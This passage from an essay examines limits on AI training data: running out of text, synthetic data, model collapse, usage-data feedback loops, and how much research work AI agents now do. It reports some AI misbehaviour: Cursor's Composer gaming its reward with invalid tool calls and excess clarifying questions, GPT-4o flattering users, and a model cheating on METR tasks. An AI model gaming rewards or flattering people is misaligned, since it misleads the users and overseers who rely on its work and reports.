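Leading companies don't publish the size of their datasets, so outsiders can't tell how much of the stock they had used by the end of 2026. A rough calculation suggests that some is left. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the top of the range that *Keep the Future Human* gives, needs about 18 trillion tokens under the Chinchilla law. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a study published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, leading models may get up to 100 times the recommended number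 of tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the same compute would use ten times as much text, about 180 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that capabilities improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, so demand for data has probably also grown more slowly than the forecast assumed.

High-quality text is running short sooner than text in general. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a training recipe of about 23 trillion tokens that repeats the best web pages several times and leaves out large pools of medium-quality ones. Companies are also buying printed books. In July 2026, 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies are buying up used books in bulk") reported single orders of between 1,000 and a million volumes. The shortage is more severe for some languages. *China's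 new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content and that Beijing plans to build national datasets by 2028. In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Forethought is optimistic about data overall but acknowledges that limited quantity and quality already reduce what companies gain from larger training runs.

### Repeating and filtering

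The easiest response is to train a model on the same text again. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) measured how quickly this stops working in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises their results: up to four passes work almost as well as fresh text, useful gains continue until about 16, and all gains end by about 40.

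Too much repetition makes a model worse, because it memorises its training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a model with 300 million parameters repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens, and the loss first fell and then rose. Techniques that discourage memorising, or that combine the predictions of several models, can postpone this, according to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026). But *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) found that larger models should make fewer passes over a fixed dataset, so repetition helps least with the largest models, where developers most need it. The 300-trillion-token estimate already counts repeated data, so repetition can't push back the 2028 date.

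Filtering improves the average quality of the text but leaves less of it. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues cite, the best results came from keeping only a tenth of the raw web text, and training on the rest was no better than repeating that tenth. Newer filters are small AI models that predict which pages will improve a larger model's performance. They save a lot of compute, but they can only select from what people have already written.

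### Text written by AI

Developers can also use AI to rewrite existing text in a more useful form. *From Data to Device* (2026) took about 84 billion tokens of German web text that a filter had rated poor and had a model rewrite them in the style of textbooks and blogs. A model trained only on the rewritten text did about as well as models trained on text that was good to begin with.

In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) worked out how much rewritten text to use in training, counting the compute needed to produce it. For general web text, the best share of rewritten text rose from under 10% in small training runs to 32% in a run of 10²² operations. For maths and code, it rose to 100%. This overstates what rewriting alone can do, because the rewriting model had been trained on better maths and code than the web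 pages contained, and some of that carried over into the rewritten text.

A second experiment removes this problem. Roberts and colleagues used only 5 billion tokens of human text. They trained a rewriting model on those tokens alone, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of originals and rewrites. At every size they tried, up to 3 billion parameters, the model trained on the mixture beat the best model trained on the originals alone. No new information was added, so the gain must have come from extra computation on the same text. However, 5 billion tokens is a tiny fraction of what a leading model uses.

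Rewriting text doesn't add facts that the original lacks. *It's All Training* (2026) trained models entirely on synthetic text built from sources such as Wikipedia. These models scored highest for factual accuracy among models of their size while using 10 to 140 times fewer tokens. But when asked about people and things outside those sources, one of the models declined to answer 67% of the time. Declining is better than making up an answer, but someone still has to collect the missing knowledge.

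### Model collapse

Training on AI output can also badly degrade models. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that when each model learns from the previous model's output, rare material disappears and the output drifts towards a bland average (The AI Downside, *Model Collapse*, 2026). They called this model collapse.

Suppose a fact appears in one document in a thousand, and a model writes a thousand new documents with the same frequencies. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. If each new model trains only on documents written by the one before it, no later model can learn the missing fact, and every generation loses more facts in the same way.

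Keeping the human data prevents much of the damage. Shumailov and colleagues saw only minor degradation when they kept a tenth of the original data. A simple calculation shows why old data helps. Suppose each generation estimates an average from a fixed number of samples, and the first estimate has an expected squared error of 1. If each generation uses only samples from the one before, the error grows to 10 after ten generations and 100 after a hundred. If developers instead keep all the earlier data, the dataset grows with every generation, but generation number i adds only 1/i² to the error, and the total never exceeds 1.65. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result for a simple statistical model in 2024 and saw the same pattern in small language models.

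The web now mixes human and AI-written text. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on 10,000 pages collected in July 2026. They found signs of AI authorship on 10% of the pages, and on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. Detectors make mistakes on individual pages, but the trend is clear. Developers can work around this for now by using web archives from before 2023, as Roberts and colleagues did, but those archives don't provide any new human text.

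### Why mathematics and code gain most

Collapse happens when errors pass from one generation of models to the next, but in some fields a program can filter out those errors by checking answers. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of maths problem one time in ten. In 20 attempts at a problem, it has an 88% chance of solving it at least once. The program can then discard the wrong attempts, which would otherwise make up about nine in ten of the training examples.

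Most writing, advice and planning has no program to check it. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that synthetic data had worked best in maths, programming and games, and that its value elsewhere was uncertain. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) still named the quality of feedback as a central limit on systems that train themselves.

Practice environments build this automatic checking into training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that an experimental model, R1-Zero, had improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on an American high-school maths competition through this kind of practice, without worked solutions from people. A model can make many different attempts at the same problem, so a limited set of tasks provides more training data than the same amount of text.

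People still have to build most of the tasks used to train AI. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments. Forethought describes companies paying former investment bankers to build example financial models, and the start-up Mechanize turning real software into exercises where an AI must reproduce it. Forethought judges that skills learned in one environment still carry over to other work only to a limited extent, so automating AI research could require separate data for most parts of the job, including choosing which experiments to run. There are few records of good research judgement to learn from, although there is plenty of code.

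David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, proposed a broader version in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They want agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own actions and the measured results, such as a user's heart rate or exam marks. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. AlphaProof needed only computing time to gain that experience, but experience from patients, factories or workplaces accumulates only as fast as events happen, and somebody has to be willing to share it.

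### Past the human level

Even in AI research, where feedback is quick, Forethought expects two data problems once AI matches the best human researchers. First, developers have improved data mainly by collecting what experts already know, but there is no better-than-human work to collect. AI would have to produce it by thinking for longer or setting itself harder tasks. Second, today's models learned existing methods from millions of tutorials and code samples. New methods don't have these when they first appear, and current models learn poorly from a handful of papers.

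Forethought thinks both problems would slow a software explosion, probably by no more than a factor of two, but neither would stop it from accelerating. It argues that the extra work is about equally large at every step. In the earlier accelerating loop, with r at 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 7% less time than the last, and this would still be true if every doubling took 50% longer.

The conclusion depends on the extra work staying constant. If making the data instead lengthened the first doubling by 10%, the second by 21%, the third by 33% and so on, each doubling would take about 3% longer than the one before, and the feedback loop would weaken. Forethought gives plausible reasons to expect the extra work to stay constant, but we won't know until someone measures how the work needed to make better data changes as models improve.

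### Better data or better algorithms

A data shortage would matter more if most of what is counted as algorithmic progress comes from better data. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that only a few algorithmic changes have had a large effect in recent years, and that better data has had a much larger effect than most of them. Millidge claims that a model of GPT-4's size trained on GPT-3's kind of data would do much worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark, even with enough of that data. Probably nobody has tested this by training such a model.

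*Pretraining progress is mostly data* compared the gains from newer text and newer model designs at a small scale. It used a published model design and a public text collection for each of several years from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different combinations. At 10¹⁹ training operations, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text helped as much as using 12 times as much compute, while switching from the 2019 design to the 2025 design helped as much as using 3.7 times as much. The two gains were mostly independent.

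This is good evidence for Millidge's claim about small models, but leading models use about ten million times as much compute. Small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, so filtering may help them more than it helps large ones. Many design improvements are meant to keep very large training runs stable, so their benefits hardly show up in small runs. The experiment also covers only the first stage of training and a set of fairly easy tests.

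*On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's algorithmic gains to a few methods that become more valuable as training runs grow. It reports that most of the new methods it tested were together worth less than a tenfold increase in compute. According to Epoch AI, the two largest gains came from the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the adoption of the Chinchilla law. Adopting the Chinchilla law largely means training on more text, which blurs the distinction between algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that this change was worth 1.75 to 4 times as much compute, depending on the size of the model.

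Little evidence supports the rival claim by Ho and colleagues that new methods will make up for a shortage by getting more out of each token. Villalobos and colleagues, including Ho, wrote that they did not know how much of the gain in efficiency came from needing less data. In September 2026, Forethought still found it unclear how much better language models had become at learning from few examples. Adopting the Chinchilla law raised the demand for data.

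Recent history partly supports both sides. According to Forethought, a shortage of good internet text held back progress in 2025, but reinforcement learning made up for it and the overall pace continued.

Even if Millidge is right, the feedback loop may not stall. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt points out that many past improvements in data came from trying different mixtures and seeing which produced the best model, and that automated researchers could do this well. But the text collections in the small experiment were mostly different selections from the same web archive, and there is a limit to how much better another selection can be.

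Two measurements would settle most of the dispute. A company could repeat the experiment with old and new data at the scale of a leading model and include tests of coding and research. It could also record how much human-made data each year's methods need to reach the same score with the same compute. If that amount fell by a factor of 2.4 a year, methods would be improving as fast as datasets used to grow, and a fixed stock of human data could sustain the old pace. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish a simpler figure, the share of their research budgets spent on data. A rising share would be an early sign that useful data is getting harder to find, although it could also mean that data has become a better investment.

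## Whether using AI produces the data that improves it

When people use AI, they create records of what they asked for, what the system did and whether they kept the result. Nobody can copy these records from the public internet. If they improve the product, and a better product attracts more use, the supply of data could grow along with AI. Businesses call this loop a data flywheel. Van Hautte (2024), the co-founder of a software company, argued in *The race for human-AI interaction usage data is on* that this loop can turn a market "into a near-monopoly", as he believes it did for Google in search.

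### A code editor that retrains on its users

Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained how Cursor uses the reactions to more than 400 million requests a day. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns the model 0.75 points, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

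0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor releases a version, records how users react and trains the model on those reactions with reinforcement learning. It must release the updated model before the next training step, because the method needs reactions to the current model's own suggestions. Each round takes one and a half to two hours.

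The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If they had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject about 49 instead of 70. So programmers got about as much useful help as before, with fewer interruptions. The data taught the model when to show nothing, which is valuable but different from teaching it to write better code.

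By March 2026 Cursor was applying the method to Composer, the model behind its coding agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts the users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it if nothing has got noticeably worse. In a randomized comparison of versions, 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in users' code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are small, and Jackson and colleagues don't report how many cycles produced them, so we can't tell whether later cycles help as much as early ones.

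Most of Composer's ability also comes from sources other than user feedback. Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot, which confirmed this in a post quoted by Willison (2026). Its successor, Composer 2.5, started from the same model and ranked third on an index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Chowdhry (2026) reports in *Cursor* that Cursor credited the improvement to more training, better practice environments and new learning methods. User feedback may have contributed, but nobody has published how much.

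### Records of delegated work

A delegated task can leave a record of a whole piece of work, while a code suggestion records only one judgement, whether to accept it. If a programmer asks an agent to speed up a program, the record may include the files the agent read, the tests that failed, where the programmer corrected a mistake, and whether the final version was used. AI developers can train a model to imitate the successful work, or turn the task into an environment where a model can practise.

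Longer tasks produce fewer judgements, though. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for several hours at a time. They think feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because the user judges a finished result. A correction halfway through a 50-step task shows which step went wrong, which even a clear verdict at the end doesn't, so a closely supervised task can be more informative than one the user leaves alone. The record of a long task may also exceed what a model can process at once. Cursor makes these records usable by training Composer to summarise its work along the way.

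Delegation matters mainly because it keeps producing new mistakes. A model that succeeds 90% of the time makes 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 attempts. At 99% it takes 100,000 attempts to make that many, and at 99.9% it takes a million. If people kept asking for the same things, use would have to grow tenfold at each step to produce as many failures. When people delegate harder work as the model improves, new failures occur without that growth in use.

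Use can't generate training data for tasks AI can't yet do, because nobody delegates those tasks to it. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, call this a "cold start" problem. They note that technology companies are hiring lawyers, doctors, bankers and journalists to produce the first training examples. Once AI can do a task, they expect ordinary use to supply most of the data.

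### What developers collect

The main developers train on individuals' data unless the individual objects, but do not train on business customers' data by default. The table draws on OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* and GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026).

| Company | Data from individual users | Individual users' choice | Business customers |
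|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT conversations and tasks for its coding agent, Codex | Can opt out | Excluded unless they opt in |
| Anthropic | Claude chats and coding sessions | Can switch training off | Not covered by the change |
| GitHub | Prompts, outputs, code snippets and context from its assistant, Copilot | Can opt out | Business and Enterprise plans excluded |

The details of data policies affect how much delegated work developers can see. OpenAI has a separate setting for training on full Codex environments. If a user who has opted out rates a response, OpenAI may still use the entire conversation. Anthropic keeps data for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. Its users previously had to switch training on and now have to switch it off (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*), though Anthropic presents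 the policy as giving them a choice.

GitHub has some evidence that the data helps. Its product chief said, without giving figures, that training on data from Microsoft employees had already raised acceptance rates, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*.

AI companies can also collect training data from their own staff. In April 2026 Meta told its American employees that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps, with occasional snapshots of their screens (Geo News, *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data*, 2026). A spokesperson told LeadDev that agents need real examples of how people use computers (*Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI*, 2026). A memo quoted in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* describes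 the aim as agents that "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review it. The recordings capture steps that a finished document doesn't show, such as which menu someone opened first.

### Why data alone runs out of steam

*A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026) studies businesses that use data to predict things such as demand or costs. Better predictions help a company make better products and sell more, and the sales generate more data. While data is scarce, this loop can speed up a company's growth. It can also trap a company that has too little data to make a good product and too few customers to get more. Some companies therefore sell at a loss or give their product away, because the data is worth more to them than the money they give up.

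The acceleration stops because prediction error can't fall below zero. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, product quality is 2 minus the total error, and 0.2 of the error comes from chance events that no data can predict.

| Data points | Error that more data could remove | Error from chance | Product quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.30 |
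| 9 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 1.79 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.20 | 1.80 |

The first data point adds 0.5 to quality, while the last 90 before the bottom row add only 0.09 combined. Data also becomes outdated in this model because customers and markets change, so a large company eventually needs all its new data just to replace the old. Farboodi and Veldkamp conclude that data alone can't sustain growth.

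They make an exception for data that companies use for research, because each advance can then build on the last and growth can continue. An AI company's records of how customers phrase their requests help with prediction, while its records of agents running experiments could be used in research to find better training methods.

### What changes when data trains AI

In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi and colleagues apply the idea to AI systems that learn to do tasks. Here data doesn't age, because a system that has learned a task can keep doing it. Each task also has its own stock of data, which grows whenever someone does the task:

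productivity of machines at a task = f × D^η

D is the amount of data relevant to the task, f is how readily machines learn the task, and η (eta) is between 0 and 1. If η is 0.5, doubling productivity takes four times as much data. As D grows, machines get better at the tasks they already do and become cheaper than people at new ones.

With a fixed stock of machines, automation advances slowly. In Farboodi and colleagues' simulations, it rises roughly with the logarithm of time, so about as much automation is added between years 10 and 100 as between years 1 and 10. But if the economy also reinvests its output in more machines, those machines do more work, that work generates more data, and the data makes every machine more productive. Output in the model then becomes infinite within a finite time, though neither more data nor more machines would be enough alone.

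The result depends on the assumption that productivity can rise without limit. Farboodi and colleagues base their formula on the scaling laws for language models, but they leave out the loss that remains even with unlimited data. They also call it a "substantial" assumption that lower loss translates into higher productivity. If productivity at each task had a ceiling, a fully automated economy could still grow fast by building more machines, but data would eventually stop accelerating that growth.

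In the model, AI use could also concentrate progress in a few fields. If software tasks have plenty of data and mostly help other software tasks, machines become so productive there that companies have less reason to use them elsewhere. A stronger data loop in software can therefore delay automation in the rest of the economy.

### Lessons from search and retail

Older businesses provide better measurements of the effect of more data than AI companies do. In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (2019), Patrick Bajari and colleagues examined Amazon's weekly demand forecasts. Forecasts improved as a product's sales history grew, but by less and less. Adding more products made almost no difference in most categories.

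The evidence on search is mixed. Van Hautte cites testimony by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that Bing was worse than Google because it had less data. But Nadella was testifying about a competitor, and Google's engineers, spending and head start could also explain the difference. In *Search Engines and Data Retention* (2017), Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker studied changes in how long search engines kept their records and found little evidence that keeping them for less time made searches less accurate. That suggests old records add little, but a search engine with few users could still lack recent data on rare queries.

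Farboodi and colleagues argue that AI training data is different in kind, because a company can copy a trained system across many uses. The Amazon result still raises the question of whether learning transfers between tasks. Data on one product did little for forecasts of another, but a general model might get better at law by practising code. Farboodi and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as seeing some evidence that coding improves general reasoning and wanting "a lot more". If such transfer is weak, general models will face the same diminishing returns on each task as Amazon did.

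### Thin feedback and flattering answers

Even heavy use can yield few useful records. In *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2026) monitored an internal assistant that serves more than 30,000 employees at the chip company NVIDIA. In three months they collected 495 examples of bad answers, or about one for every 60 employees. These were enough to fix specific faults. For example, they retrained a model with 8 billion parameters to send questions to the right part of the system. It replaced a model with 70 billion parameters, achieving 96% accuracy and cutting delay by 70%. The changes made the assistant faster and cheaper but did not broaden its abilities.

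Users' reactions can also reward the wrong behaviour. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer then learned to make invalid requests on tasks it would probably fail, because it wasn't penalised for them. Later, it asked more and more clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff noticed both problems and changed the rewards. Jackson and colleagues argue that such behaviour is easier to catch with real users than in simulations, because people complain when their work doesn't get done.

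People are less likely to complain about an answer that flatters them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that agreed with users too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said that an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. As people delegate work they can't easily check, their approval becomes a weaker sign that the work is right.

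AI developers often can't train on the most valuable records. Companies do much of the long, specialised work that developers want to learn from, but the default terms exclude company data from training. Some organisations add their own restrictions, such as Washington State University, whose *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars staff from using personal Copilot plans on university code unless they switch training off and get written approval. Developers can ask business customers to share their data, as OpenAI does, but a law firm, for example, has little reason to help train a system that its competitors can also rent.

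*Contracting, Pricing, and Data Collection Under the AI Flywheel Effect* models a company that pays another firm to build its AI. In the model, extra data changes the provider's incentive to put in effort, and collecting more data per user beyond a certain point can lower the company's profit.

### How to tell whether the loop compounds

In a simple version of the loop, 1% more data raises a product's quality by b%, 1% higher quality raises use by a%, and each use adds one record. As in the research loop, growth accelerates only if a times b is greater than 1, so researchers would need to measure both. If b is 0.1, doubling the data improves quality by about 7%, and growth accelerates only if a 1% improvement in quality raises use by more than 10%. A single company could see use rise that much if a small lead draws customers away from its rivals. But those customers were already producing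 data elsewhere, so the company's gain adds much less to AI progress as a whole. Total use grows when new people adopt AI or existing users delegate more.

AI companies could estimate b by training two copies of the same model with equal compute, one on usage data and the other on different data that cost the same, then testing both on tasks neither had seen. Repeating this for several releases would show whether the benefit of usage data grows or shrinks. To estimate a, they could give randomly chosen users the better model and measure how much more work they delegate. Cursor already runs such comparisons but has published single results rather than a series.

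Outsiders can't yet tell whether usage records are replacing the data that AI companies buy. If they were, a company's spending on paid experts should fall for tasks that its customers already delegate often, while its models kept improving at those tasks. But Cunningham and colleagues found almost no estimates of how much AI companies spend on data. They suggest piecing together partial figures from suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI.

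## How much work can be delegated and how much time that saves

Delegating work to AI produces usage records, but it speeds up AI research only if the results are good enough to use. A model may score well on tests of tasks that nobody gives it at work, and even a heavily used model may produce results that employees throw away.

### Longer tasks and paid projects

In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by METR's November 2026 update, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks of about a working week, and that the length of tasks they could handle was doubling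 every 3.6 months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, had forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 as companies ran out of room to expand reinforcement learning, but no slowdown had appeared by November.

The longest horizons are the least certain. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. A different result on one of those five would change the success rate at that length by 20 percentage points. Even at shorter lengths, the choice of tasks often makes the horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, according to a March note by METR (2026).

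Kinniment and colleagues relied partly on estimates for the lengths of the longest tasks in their November update, presumably because paying professionals to spend weeks on each one would be slow and expensive. METR's method averages only the successful human attempts. If half the people who try a ten-hour task give up, the task is harder than its average time suggests. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Cheating, by contrast, can make a model's horizon look too long. Metavert reports that METR could not give a robust horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on the tasks.

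A model can also pass a test without cheating and still produce work that isn't good enough to use. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study of fixes that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the benchmark's tests.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer to paid work. It uses projects that freelancers were paid to complete, in fields such as architecture, video and game design. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they rate the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

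| Model | Automation rate | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% each | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Anthropic, November 2026 |

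The best rate rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* tested the newer models with stronger tools, which accounts for some of the rise. Fable 5.2 still fell short of the freelancer on nearly six projects in ten. Freelance projects are also unusually easy to delegate, since the client has already written down what they want and doesn't expect the freelancer to have inside knowledge of the business.

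### What AI companies hand over

Before Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged. By May 2026 it wrote over 80%. Anthropic compares the change to an engineer's career. A new engineer fixes an export button as instructed, a more experienced one finds out why the network slows down under heavy load, and a senior one decides what the team should build next quarter. By Anthropic's account, Claude can now do the second kind of work, while people still do most of the third.

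In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude tried one setting after another, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the same work would have taken a person two to three days.

Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months before. A session counts as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. Another Claude model judges this, and it may miss faults that engineers discover later. The rate also covers only tasks that employees thought worth delegating. Anthropic says AI completed 26% of research and development in August with only high-level supervision. That figure is a better guide to how far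 delegation has gone, though it depends on what counts as high-level supervision.

OpenAI's staff moved from chatting with AI to delegating work to it within about a year. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT remained the default tool inside the company for the first few months after the release of Codex, its coding agent. By June 2026, Codex accounted for 99.8% of the tokens the two products generated for employees, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). Employees may have delegated a smaller share of their work, or even of their requests, because an agent may generate many thousands of tokens on one task, while a chatbot may answer a question in a few hundred.

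In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

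According to the announcement, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, points out that this figure measures how long the agents ran, not what they produced, although Fortune (2026) described it as more than three days of research output for each day that people work. An agent that runs all night without making progress adds far more to the total than one that finishes a day's work in ten minutes. Jungco also reports that researchers had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

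Results in OpenAI's follow-up, published in November, vary a lot by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running finished models. Those coding failures matter for the feedback loop because it depends partly on running AI researchers more cheaply.

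People who want to stop checking every result need a success rate well above 50%. Naam's comparison implies that at 80% success, the horizon on real work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Some failures may have been on tasks that nobody could have completed, which would make these figures too low. Even so, agents with a horizon of a working week in METR's tests could need attention several times a day.

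Delegation also costs money. Udinmwen reports that some researchers' coding agents use as much as $23,000 of computing a day. That would come to $5.75 million over 250 working days, more than most researchers earn, so a company that spent this much on everyone would have to save much more than a few hours per person to justify the expense. It might still be worthwhile if the alternative were waiting months for a result.

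### Choosing experiments and judging ideas

The work people still do themselves is mostly judgement, and the evidence on how well models can do it seems contradictory. Claude agents have outperformed researchers on a project with a clear score, but models are still worse than people at grading arguments.

Anthropic tested its models' judgement on sessions from its own research. It collected 129 moments when a researcher, working with Claude on an open problem, had taken a detour. It gave models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. A judge that could see how the session ended compared each model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for the best model in November 2025 and 64% for the best in April 2026. With a sample this small, each figure could be off by about nine points. The result shows progress between models,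 but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

Agents have also done a whole research project in alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. In April 2026 Anthropic asked Claude agents to work out how a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and how to score it. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

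Models do worse when a task has no clear score. In METR's November update, according to Newsroom America, models fell short of people at grading philosophical arguments. METR's staff also found none of the results useful when models designed new AI evaluations, though newer models such as Opus 5.5 improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" on that task.

These results are compatible because the two kinds of task give the model different feedback. A model that chooses and runs experiments gets a result after each one. It can make a poor first choice, get a disappointing result and try something else, and its final score depends on what it found. A model that grades an argument or a research proposal has only the text, with no experimental result to check its grade against.

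Training probably widens the difference. Companies can build practice environments in which a good experiment improves a measured result, but it may take years to find out whether a research proposal was good, and nobody finds out how a rejected one would have turned out.

The feedback loop depends a lot on how much time and computing power it takes to replace judgement with trial and error. If two ideas each take an hour to test on a small model, an AI company can test both and doesn't need to know in advance which is better. If each requires a full training run lasting three months, choosing the wrong one wastes those months and a lot of computing power.

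### More code and a little more software

The best-known trial of AI's effect on programmers is now mainly of historical interest. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR asked 16 experienced developers to list 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, then randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after finishing they still believed it had saved 20%.

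METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that the method no longer worked properly. Returning developers finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR suspected that the estimates were too low because the trial tended to miss the people and tasks with the largest gains. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to join, and others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

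Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared how much programmers coded with how much software they released, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. A programmer who writes code faster still has to agree on what to build, review the code, test it and persuade people to use the software. If the 180% applied to everyone and the other work went no faster, a 30% gain in releases would imply that coding makes up about 36% of the work behind a release. Coding's share could well be larger, since 180% is the upper end of the results.

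Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI research if people can't read code as quickly as Claude writes it. The company now uses an automated reviewer to check every proposed change. When run on old code, the reviewer found roughly a third of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai, which would have saved engineers some trouble but still let the rest through.

### From eight times the code to a researcher's uplift

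In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic itself says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July note, METR (2026) tries to work out what it implies for uplift, meaning how many times more work a person gets done with AI than without it:

U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

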